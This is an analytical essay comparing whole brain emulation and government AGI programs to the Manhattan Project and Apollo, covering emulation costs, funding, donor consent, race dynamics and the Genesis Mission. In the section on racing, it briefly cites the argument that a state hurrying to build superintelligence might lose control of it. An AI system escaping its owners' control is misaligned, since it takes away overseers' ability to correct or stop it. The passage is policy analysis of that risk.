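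| Last to arrive | Newer price data | Older price data | Likely start | Could money hurry it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 56% | 32% | Gradual and expensive | Yes, by buying more hardware |
| Modeling | 35% | 51% | Sudden, with cheap hardware waiting | Only partly |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Sudden, with few people copied | Yes, by buying more microscopes |

Changing the price data alone changed which technology most often came last, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. They also exclude the futures in which computers never become powerful enough for emulation, which were 20 percent of the total with the newer data and 51 percent with the older.

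The three technologies might arrive together. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation has no obvious technological threshold, because the fields behind it support one another and can advance together. Better microscopes create demand for better image software, and better models create demand for faster computers. The Allen Institute reports large advances in recording, mapping and modeling, which is consistent with this argument. But the same links can slow the whole effort, since researchers have less reason to improve a microscope if nobody can use its images.

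Money buys scanning and computing more easily than understanding, as Sandberg and Bostrom also noted. This is a problem for a crash program meant to produce a decisive lead, because a breakthrough in modeling could produce the most sudden change but is also the hardest to buy. A small laboratory in another country might make that breakthrough first, and it might be a set of equations that anyone could read.

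### Running an emulation at today's prices

The memo's estimate of what it would cost to run a human emulation goes roughly as follows:

1. A fairly detailed model, with five compartments in each neuron, would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second to run at human speed. Nearly all of them would be for synapses.
2. An H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies have used, can do about 67 trillion suitable operations a second. The emulation would therefore need about 200,000 of them.
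3. Most synapses are idle at any given moment. A program that updated each synapse only when a signal reached it could cut the work to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second.
4. Memory then becomes the limit. The 3 to 5 petabytes of data about the synapses have to stay in fast memory, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes.
5. The memo puts the requirement at 10,000 to 40,000 chips, and takes 20,000 as its central figure. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $40,000 an hour.

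The central figure of 20,000 H100s looks somewhat optimistic. Three petabytes would fill about 37,500 of them, so 20,000 would be enough only if programmers had found a way to shrink the data by almost half. Newer chips have more memory, though, so an owner would need fewer of them. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, especially since nobody knows how detailed the simulated neurons have to be.

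Electricity would be a smaller expense. Twenty thousand H100s draw about 14 megawatts at full power, excluding cooling, compared with about 20 watts for a brain. In a few of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulation needed more electricity than the whole world produced.

An emulation couldn't think fast enough to justify its price. The model has to update every neuron ten times per simulated millisecond, and all the chips have to finish each update before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds per update, but the arithmetic for the neurons alone takes about 11. According to the memo, five times human speed is feasible, which would bring the price down to $8,000 for each hour of human work, about 40 times what a senior professional costs.

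The memo forecasts that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. One percent of them could run 20 emulations at the end of 2026 and 50 a year later. With Shulman's trick of restarting from a rested copy, 20 emulations working day and night at five times human speed could do the work of about 400 people on 40-hour weeks. That would be a useful laboratory, but smaller than Los Alamos. A government that commandeered every AI chip in the world at the end of 2026 could run 2,000 emulations, but it would have no chips left for AI, which the memo predicts will do the same work far more cheaply.

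Sandberg counted computing as ready when a project with a budget of up to $1 billion could run one emulation. Twenty thousand H100s at $30,000 each would cost $600 million, so computing may already be ready by that standard. Modeling and scanning are not ready, so one of them may come last. If someone solved both tomorrow, the result would be an astonishing demonstration but would supply very little labor.

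The price of running an emulation should fall the longer emulation takes to arrive. It would have to fall 40-fold for an emulation running at five times human speed to match a professional's wage. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, that will take about 13 years, until around 2040. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, by which time emulations would be several times cheaper than professionals. Computing may not keep getting cheaper at that rate, but a later emulation would still be cheaper to run, which is the main reason Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer sooner.

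The same reasoning is discouraging for a government in a hurry, because the earlier a crash program finished, the fewer copies it could afford to run. The first bombs were scarce too, but each could destroy a city, while a single emulation could do roughly one person's work.

### Grades of success

Half a critical mass of plutonium produces no nuclear explosion, but a partly successful emulation could be quite useful. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a series of achievements that starts well below what most people would call success. The first are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. Next is a "functional" emulation, which shows basic activity typical of the species, such as the rhythms of sleep and waking. A project could achieve and announce a functional emulation of a human brain that couldn't hold a conversation.

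The higher grades differ in what an owner could do with the copies:

| Grade | What it could do | Evidence that it works | What copies would be good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Behave like its species, and perhaps like one animal | It still responds to training the animal had before the scan | Research |
| Frozen human | Think briefly, without learning | It can answer questions and solve short problems | Very short tasks |
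| Generic human | Think and learn, without any one person's past | It learns over months as a person would | Work, after an education |
| Personal | Think and learn, with one person's memories and skills | People who know the person recognize it | Skilled work immediately |

Only a personal emulation fully fits the argument about copying. A frozen emulation comes close, because Shulman's short-lived copies don't have to learn anything that lasts beyond the task. But he had in mind tasks of up to an hour, and according to the memo, a frozen emulation can be expected to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

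A generic emulation would have the opposite problem. It could learn, but it might begin with little or no education, since knowledge depends on wiring details that differ between people. If it had to start from infancy, 20 years of upbringing would take four years at five times human speed and cost about $1.4 billion at today's prices. The owner would pay that only once, because every copy would inherit the education. But according to the memo, Schons's forecast for the late 2040s seems to be for an emulation that is both generic and frozen. Even if he is right, the first human emulation might be uneducated and unable to learn.

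Researchers would emulate animals first, and rivals would learn from each success that the method works and roughly how to scale it up. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can make a whole emulation without first making partial ones, which AI researchers could use to build more dangerous systems. On that view, the most important effects of a crash program might come from its intermediate products. An unfinished bomb is useless, so the Manhattan Project had nothing comparable to sell or leak along the way except knowledge.

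### What would count as a test shot?

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the original can't tell whether they are talking to the person or the emulation. This was a demanding test in 2008. Now a chatbot given someone's emails and messages can imitate that person fairly well, so a convincing conversation would no longer be strong evidence that an emulation had succeeded.

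A better test would use memories that were never recorded, and it is probably the closest thing emulation could have to the Trinity test. Before the scan, the volunteer could write down a few hundred private memories on paper and seal them away. Examiners who hadn't seen the answers would then question the emulation. A chatbot would have no access to details such as what the volunteer's grandmother kept in her kitchen drawer. The questioning would take only an afternoon, and if the emulation got most of the answers right, that would be strong evidence that the scan had captured a particular mind.

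But a frozen emulation could pass the memory test and still be unable to learn, and passing would not show that the emulation was healthy. The memo notes that drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how people think, and suggests that slightly wrong rules for plasticity might have effects like those of long-term drug use. An emulation could seem fine on the first day and be confused or unstable by the third month. At five times human speed, checking for a year's worth of such changes would take ten weeks. An owner who wanted a thousand trustworthy copies would have to wait for the result or take a considerable risk.

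Even then, it would remain open whether the emulation was conscious and whether it was the same person as the volunteer. Sandberg and Bostrom put consciousness and personal identity at the top of their ladder and describe the criteria for them as philosophical. The volunteer would presumably care about the answers, even if a government interested only in labor might not.

AI has had no equivalent of the Trinity test. OpenAI's GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs in 2019, GPT-3 could do many small language tasks in 2020, and GPT-4 passed professional exams in 2023. Competitors could try each new model and start catching up within months. Even ChatGPT, which surprised the public in November 2022, was based on a model that OpenAI had finished earlier that year. People have argued over whether particular releases counted as AGI, and no demonstration has settled the question.

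AI models can also be copied for the price of hardware, so they partly test the dispute between Shulman and Hanson. So far the evidence favors Hanson, because several companies have stayed close to one another and none has turned its copies into a lasting lead. This evidence isn't strong, though, because Shulman's argument assumes copies that can do the whole job of a skilled researcher, which the models couldn't do for most of that time.

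A human emulation would probably have a sharper threshold for commercial usefulness than AI has had. A company can sell an AI model that does half of a lawyer's work and use the revenue to build a better one. An emulation company probably couldn't fund itself this way, because nobody would hire an emulated lawyer who was lucid only half the time.

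## What did the war supply, and could anything replace it?

An emulation project would need a funder willing to pay for years before anything worked. The war gave the bomb project such a funder. It also gave Groves powers that civilian programs rarely get, and it gave scientists personal reasons to join. Emulation has almost none of these advantages today.

### What Groves could do

The Manhattan Project began with fear of Germany. German chemists had discovered fission, and Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working for the Nazi government. Preston (2017) argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove the Allies to build a bomb first. Working from fragmentary intelligence, they wrongly assumed that Germany was trying to build one too. By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for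 the Bomb*, and they never turned their research into an industrial program. So while Oak Ridge and Hanford were being built, the United States was mostly racing against a German bomb effort that did not exist.

The fear was still enough to put the bomb ahead of other war work. American factories filled military orders according to priority ratings, and the project's rating was too low when Groves took over. Within days he took Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, a letter that would let the project use AAA, the highest rating. By Groves's own account, Nelson refused at first, but signed after Groves said he would have to tell the president to abandon the project because the board wouldn't cooperate.

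Even with a high priority rating, the project couldn't get enough copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge, so the Treasury lent it about 14,700 tons of silver instead.

Until early 1944 the Army paid for all this out of general funds, without telling Congress what it was buying. Senator Harry Truman ran a committee that investigated waste in war contracts, and in 1943 it began asking about the plant at Hanford. The secretary of war telephoned Truman to say that the plant was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. He learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that much of this secrecy was meant mainly to keep the Germans from finding out.

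Groves had unusual authority over science and industry. He answered to a small committee that rarely interfered, and he could choose sites, sign contracts and move people between laboratories. DuPont agreed to build Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. The Army took the land it wanted, and several thousand people had to leave their homes, some with a few weeks' notice.

Many of the physicists had personal reasons for urgency. Szilard, Frisch, Peierls and Hans Bethe had all fled the Nazis. Fermi left Italy after it passed racial laws that threatened his Jewish wife. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, had left his wife behind in Poland. They knew some of the scientists on the other side and had a good idea of what a German victory would mean.

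The war also made waste acceptable. The project spent about $27 million on plants to make heavy water, an alternative to graphite for slowing neutrons. Hanford's graphite reactors worked without it. In peacetime, a congressional committee might have asked why the government had built the plants, but during the war Groves could reasonably call them insurance.

### The fear outlasted the German program

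Groves sent a team called the Alsos Mission to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out what the Germans had achieved. When Strasbourg fell in November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, the team captured papers showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

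Historians disagree about when the Allies became certain that Germany posed no atomic threat. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, says 1944, while Preston says it was shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. In either case, the United States could have stopped the project before the Trinity test.

Rotblat was one of the few who did stop. He recalled that he began to doubt the German threat as soon as he reached Los Alamos in early 1944, because the Americans were still far from a bomb despite an enormous effort and resources almost untouched by war (Underwood 2009, in *Joseph Rotblat*). In an essay written about forty years later, he also recalled his shock when Groves remarked over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

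Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project late in 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. According to *Rotblat Account*, security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going, so the official reason was worry about his wife. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

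Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought that these people, who at least had scruples, were a minority. The CERN Courier reports that few people at the laboratory questioned continuing, although it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered.

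The project continued partly because the country was still at war. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against Japan. But the project's size had also become a reason to finish it, because stopping would have meant explaining the money already spent. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that a failure would bring relentless investigation.

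Fear of Germany only had to sustain the Manhattan Project until its factories were nearly finished. A scare about a rival could start an emulation program in the same way, and the program might continue after the scare turned out to be false. But it would be easier to cancel than the Manhattan Project, at least in its early years, when it would consist of experiments with no finish date. The Human Brain Project continued for eight years after its critics had largely won, but it did so by giving up the goal of simulating a human brain.

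### Who is paying for brain research now

| What the war supplied | What emulation has today |
|---|---|
| A feared rival | No government that is visibly close |
| Priority for materials | The open market, where AI companies compete for the same chips |
| Hidden money | Public grants, gifts and venture capital |
| One commander | Scattered laboratories and a few startups |
| Refugees with a motive | Enthusiasts, some of whom fear death or dangerous AI |
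| Tolerance of waste | Grants that reviewers compare and committees audit |

Public evidence suggests that American brain programs have other goals. The NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025) aims to find unifying principles of brain function and develop treatments fitted to individual patients. Its budget grew to $680 million by 2023 but fell to $321 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Funding this unstable would be a poor basis for a crash program.

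The White House has at least used the language of a crash program. In *Science*, a July report to the president, its science director, Kratsios (2026), suggested "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping the wiring of mammalian brains. A possible first project would map the circuits for reward and motivation in several small mammals. He argues that this could lead to treatments for depression, addiction and autism, and to ideas for making AI more robust. He cites *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, in which Marblestone and Payne propose mapping the brains of five small mammals for $150 million over five years, less than half a percent of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

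Neuroscientists were wary of even this proposal. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah worries that large projects will squeeze out basic research, which has already lost federal funding. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, a pioneer of brain mapping, points out that companies joined the field only after universities had created it, and he doubts that people simply trying to get rich would have started it. In 1942, a physicist with similar worries about his field could be told that the country was at war.

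In October 2026 the administration followed the report with science initiatives worth $6 billion. AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026) describes support for AI in science, computing facilities, faster doctoral training and experiments with how to award grants. Brain research isn't on the list. NIH (2026) made an announcement at the same event about grants for young researchers and recruitment. Some of the $6 billion may well reach neuroscience laboratories, but neither source describes anything like an emulation program.

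Other national brain projects also have different stated aims. China's, which began in 2021, covers brain disease, cognition and brain-inspired computing. Japan's has concentrated on marmosets.

American intelligence has already paid for brain mapping through the MICrONS project, although the researchers published their results, as GeekWire reported. A government could keep an emulation program secret, but one on the scale of Oak Ridge would be hard to hide now. Even in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Emulation is such a small field that colleagues would notice if a few dozen of its best people stopped publishing, and microscope makers would notice an order for thousands of instruments.

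A small program would be easier to hide. The first stage that Schons proposes would cost only about $100 million, while American intelligence agencies spend around $100 billion a year. The public evidence against a secret brain-scanning factory is therefore fairly good, but the evidence against a secret laboratory is weak.

Private donors are more visible. In November 2026 Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of scans of roughly 100 people. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, are its main supporters, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), and Stanford won't disclose the amount. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head and can't resolve individual neurons, so the result won't be an emulation. But the project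 does show that rich people will pay for ambitious brain models without a war.

### Apollo, a mobilization without a war

The Apollo program is the best evidence that a government can mobilize in peacetime. At its peak, it took the same share of the US economy as the Manhattan Project had.

On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. A few days later, a US-sponsored invasion of Cuba failed badly at the Bay of Pigs. In a one-page memo on April 20, President Kennedy asked his vice president whether there was any space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". He was still choosing a contest and hadn't decided on the Moon.

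The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun answered that the Soviets had bigger rockets and would probably win any race to put a small laboratory in orbit. But landing people on the Moon would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had. Both countries would have to build one from scratch, so the Soviet lead would matter much less. On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade.

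The goal of landing on the Moon was easy to understand and had a deadline, and everyone would know whether it had been met. Kennedy cared mainly about beating the Soviets. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space", and said the spending made sense only if Americans got to the Moon first.

Public enthusiasm for Apollo was weaker than people now remember. The historian Roger Launius found that polls in the 1960s usually showed that a majority thought the program wasn't worth its cost, except around the time of the first landing in July 1969. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 percent in 1966, while the agency was still building the rockets and spacecraft, and had fallen to about 1 percent by 1975. NASA canceled the last three planned landings in 1970, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972.

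Apollo helps the case for emulation by showing that national pride can partly replace war as a motive. But von Braun could compare American and Soviet rockets because he knew what a Moon landing required. A president who asked for a similar comparison on emulation today wouldn't get one, because nobody knows how much detail a working copy of a brain needs or which country is closest to making one.

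After Apollo had put twelve people on the Moon, the US government moved the money elsewhere. A government that paid for emulation mainly to be first might also lose interest after one success, when a single copy would still cost thousands of dollars an hour to run and most of the work of making it useful remained.

### What could make emulation urgent

A foreign success could take the war's place if it were easy to verify. Amateur radio operators around the world could hear Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead. Perhaps the closest equivalent would be for a Chinese or American laboratory to emulate a mouse and let outsiders confirm that the copy remembered a maze only the living mouse had learned. Governments might then decide that emulating a human would take only time and money.

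Claims that nobody can check are less likely to start a race. Eon's announcement that it had emulated a fly got plenty of attention but didn't start one. But the Manhattan Project began without a visible German success, and the German program turned out to be small. If one country's brain researchers suddenly stopped publishing, another country might assume they were making secret progress on emulation.

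A halt to AI development could also create demand for emulation. If the main governments stopped building more capable AI because they feared losing control of it, they would still want the very large supply of skilled thinking they had hoped to get from it. Emulation might look like a safer way to get it, as it did to davidad. A halt would also weaken the argument that AI will arrive first and do the emulation research anyway.

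But emulations would need chips that governments would probably restrict to enforce a halt, and the research would go more slowly without better AI to help. Regulators might restrict emulation as well, since partial emulations could teach people how to build the banned kind of AI. A halt could also create demand for emulation without urgency, since nobody would need to hurry if everyone expected it to hold. The case for a crash program would be strongest if people expected the halt to collapse in ten or fifteen years.

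### Finding someone to scan

Whatever the motive, the program would face a problem that the bomb project never had, because the proposed methods for scanning a whole brain in enough detail destroy it. Small samples can come from surgery. The cubic millimeter of human cortex that researchers have mapped came from a patient being treated for epilepsy. But a whole brain has to come from someone who is dead or about to die.

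Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of the heart stopping, so the best results come from pumping preservatives through the blood vessels immediately afterward or while the heart is still beating. Doing it while the heart is beating kills the patient. In 2018 Nectome, an American startup that described its method as "100 percent fatal", hoped to offer it to terminally ill people under California's assisted-dying law. MIT soon cut its ties with the company after criticism from neuroscientists.

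California's assisted-dying law requires patients to be terminally ill and to take the drug themselves, so it is poorly suited to a procedure that a surgeon performs. A program could instead begin the procedure immediately after a patient had legally died. Surgeons in Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands already recover organs shortly after assisted deaths, so hospitals know how to arrange something similar. The brain might be in slightly worse condition, and nobody knows how much that would matter.

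The choice of donors would also matter to a crash program. In Shulman's scenario, the leading nation scans a few carefully chosen people, presumably healthy and very good at their jobs. Most people who qualify for assisted dying are old or seriously ill, and some have brain disease. The program could wait for a suitable candidate to become seriously ill, or it could ask a healthy one to die. Governments ask soldiers to risk death, but rarely ask anyone to accept certain death on a scheduled date. A generic emulation would avoid part of this problem because it could use many ordinary donors, none of whom would have to wonder about waking up as a copy.

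Some people volunteer to have their bodies cut up after death. Susan Potter, a Colorado woman, agreed in 2000 to let researchers freeze her body, slice it and photograph it for medical students, and she spent the next fifteen years getting to know the man who would do it. Technicians eventually cut her body into about 27,000 slices. The first body used this way belonged to Joseph Jernigan, whom Texas executed in 1993. He had agreed to donate his body to science but apparently didn't know about the plan to put pictures of every slice on the internet.

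The Manhattan Project's record on consent is a reason to worry about secrecy. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to see how the body handled it. Almost none had given informed consent, and most Americans didn't hear about it until the 1990s. A secret emulation program with a deadline would face similar temptations and have an even stronger reason to look for people who couldn't refuse. An open program would have to persuade donors and voters, which would probably take years.

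Even a willing donor can't fully consent on behalf of the copy. The first human emulation might be confused, in distress or unable to form new memories, and it would feel about that as the donor would. Research rules normally let a volunteer withdraw at any time. Here the donor would be dead, so the program would have to decide before the scan whether the copy could ask to be switched off and who would have to respond to the request.

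## What have the calls for a Manhattan Project for AI proposed, and what came of them?

The best-known call came in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China asked for a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress didn't create one. The Trump administration has since invoked the Manhattan Project to promote AI for scientific research, and in 2026 it gained some influence over when companies release their most capable models. But private companies still choose what to build, pay for most of it and own the result.

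### The commission's proposal

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI first among its 32 recommendations. All 12 members of the bipartisan commission voted for the report.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added in the same sentence that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first half of this definition but fail the second. Experts could therefore disagree about whether the program had finished, whereas everyone at the Trinity test could tell that the bomb had worked.

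In one of two specific requests, the commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to fund those contracts. Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, which is awkward for a company building a data center over several years.

The other was a "DX rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The Pentagon can give its orders one of two priority ratings, and suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others. The DX rating is the modern counterpart of the AAA rating that Groves extracted from the War Production Board.

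The proposal has no budget, site, director or organization. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were also carried out through contracts with industry.

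That is true but incomplete. DuPont built Hanford, and other companies ran the plants at Oak Ridge, but the government owned those plants and everything they made. The commissioners didn't specify whether the government would own the AGI it paid for or just be the first customer, and that is probably the most important thing to decide about such a program.

### The evidence of a Chinese race

Kuiken argued that the United States should hurry because it would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first, according to The Washington Times (2024). Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was already racing.

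Critics complained that the commission had published almost no evidence for this. Its full report runs to nearly 800 pages but mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States build it. Critics also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aims for world leadership by 2030, but its numerical targets are for the size of the industry. All this reminded some critics of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although it had deployed only about four.

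Kuiken's reply to this kind of objection, which he gave to Axios, was that the United States should assume it could be surprised at any time and shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones, and its founder had openly said that he wanted to build AGI. This is good evidence that DeepSeek was ambitious, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI.

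The Allies reasoned the same way about Germany. They were wrong about the German program, but the policy was defensible because a German bomb would have been a catastrophe and the United States was already at war. Kuiken's argument, however, would justify the same program whether or not China was racing. Kuiken also ignores the possibility that an American crash program would start that race.

### What Congress did with it

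When Axios interviewed the commissioners in February 2025, they were still taking the report around to lawmakers, and Congress was busy with the budget. Congress hasn't established or funded the program since.

The closest Congress has come to a Manhattan Project for AI is ordering the Pentagon to form a committee on it, in the defense policy act of December 2025. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead this "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" of senior officials. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) lists its duties, which include planning how the military would adopt AGI, keeping humans able to override it, and studying whether adversaries are pursuing it, but do not include building it.

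The committee has no staff or budget of its own. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026) points out that it has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. The Pentagon was supposed to establish it by April 1, 2026, but three months later there was no public sign that it had. Even Roosevelt's uranium committee had a little money to spend within four months of its first meeting.

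### How big could a government project be?

Before the commission took up the idea, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024 that forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined that the AI companies would join more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

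Aschenbrenner's main reason was the risk of theft. A trained model is a file that a spy can copy, and he thought no startup could protect one from a determined government. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make AI safe, which a company racing its rivals could not. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* makes a related case for the Army, which built and guarded the secret towns where scientists worked in the 1940s.

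Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, compared AGI's potential importance to that of the atomic bomb but thought it was too late for governments to monopolize the technology. In 1942, no one was selling reactors and almost everyone who knew how to build one was willing to work for the government, whereas the people who know how to build advanced AI already work for companies with customers and shareholders.

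Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, so it is too early to call him wrong. The government has become more involved, as he expected, but it hasn't gathered the researchers or the computers in one place.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2025 how much a government could achieve with a Manhattan Project for AI. They assumed a budget of about 0.8 percent of GDP, or roughly $250 billion a year. That is twice the share of GDP that Stine gives for the Manhattan Project at its peak. They calculated that if the government also pooled the country's AI chips, it could train a single model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is around 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, and about two years ahead of the trend at the time. Electricity was the most obvious obstacle, but they thought the government could overcome it with emergency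 powers.

The estimate concerns the size of a training run and doesn't show that the resulting model would be AGI. It also assumes that the government would use most of its chips to train one model, whereas Groves paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so a government project would change who controls the chips more than how much the country spends.

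### Would a race be self-defeating?

A project of that size would be easy to detect, because its data centers would use as much power as a large city and satellites could photograph them during construction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would try to stop it. If China believed the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, it could hack the project, corrupt its training runs or, in the extreme, attack its data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, so the objection didn't come only from people opposed to military AI.

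The Second World War has a precedent for this. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork, the plant in Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water, and American bombers attacked the plant that November. Germany never attacked Oak Ridge, which it couldn't reach and knew almost nothing about, but a rival today would know where the American data centers are.

The argument's weak point is the threat of sabotage. An attack on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers, so China would have to be very sure that a training run was dangerous before attacking, and nobody knows how to recognize such a run in advance. Hacking is more believable, but a victim with backups could lose a few weeks and carry on. So the threat might make a crash program slower and more secretive without preventing it.

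Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a more general objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that the assumptions that justify a race to superintelligence also make it dangerous. They say a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. If so, the losing side has a strong reason to strike before the winner finishes. The winner, having hurried, may lose control of what it has built. If it keeps control, the people in charge of the AI may have too much power for a democracy to restrain.

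They also dispute the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose each country gets 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back:

- Holding back is worth 3p on average.
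- Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p.

Holding back is better whenever p, the chance that the other side holds back, is more than one half, so inspections that make each side more confident in the other could end the race. If racing alone were worth 4 points, racing would be worth 1 + 3p on average. Holding back would be worth only 3p, so each side would do better to race however much it trusted the other.

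The dispute therefore depends on how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman think winning alone would be bad even for the winner, because of the risks of war and lost control. Kuiken told Axios he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. He acknowledged risks along the way but clearly valued winning much more highly. AGI could also bring a large but not decisive advantage, as the bomb did for the United States after 1945. Racing would then be less dangerous, but there would also be less reason for a crash program.

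### The Genesis Mission

President Trump came closest to adopting the commission's language on November 24, 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared it to Apollo.

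Unlike the commission's proposal, the Genesis Mission is meant to use AI to speed up science. The order directed the Department of Energy, whose laboratories descend from the Manhattan Project's, to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents in one platform. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

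By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and the Department of Energy had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). The projects involved 342 institutions, and one was a $60 million effort to use AI in designing and running nuclear facilities (ANI, *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission*, 2026). Another round of awards in October brought the total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

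Five billion dollars is a lot for a science program, but it is only about 15 percent of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The government is also spending it very differently. Nearly 300 teams are working on different problems, and a failure in fusion would not stop the work in biotechnology. The order repeatedly makes the work subject to available appropriations, whereas Groves had almost unlimited funding.

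The order directs agencies to coordinate their AI research while "avoiding duplication of effort", which is especially hard to reconcile with the comparison because a crash program duplicates effort on purpose. Avoiding duplication is a sensible way to get good value from a research budget, and governments normally try to fund science that way.

### The government and the companies' models

The government's dealings with AI companies have been more improvised. In January 2025 Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion of private money on data centers. That July the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with what those companies spend. The Department of Energy also picked Oak Ridge as one of four federal sites where companies could build AI data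 centers, so some of the Manhattan Project's land may be used for AI.

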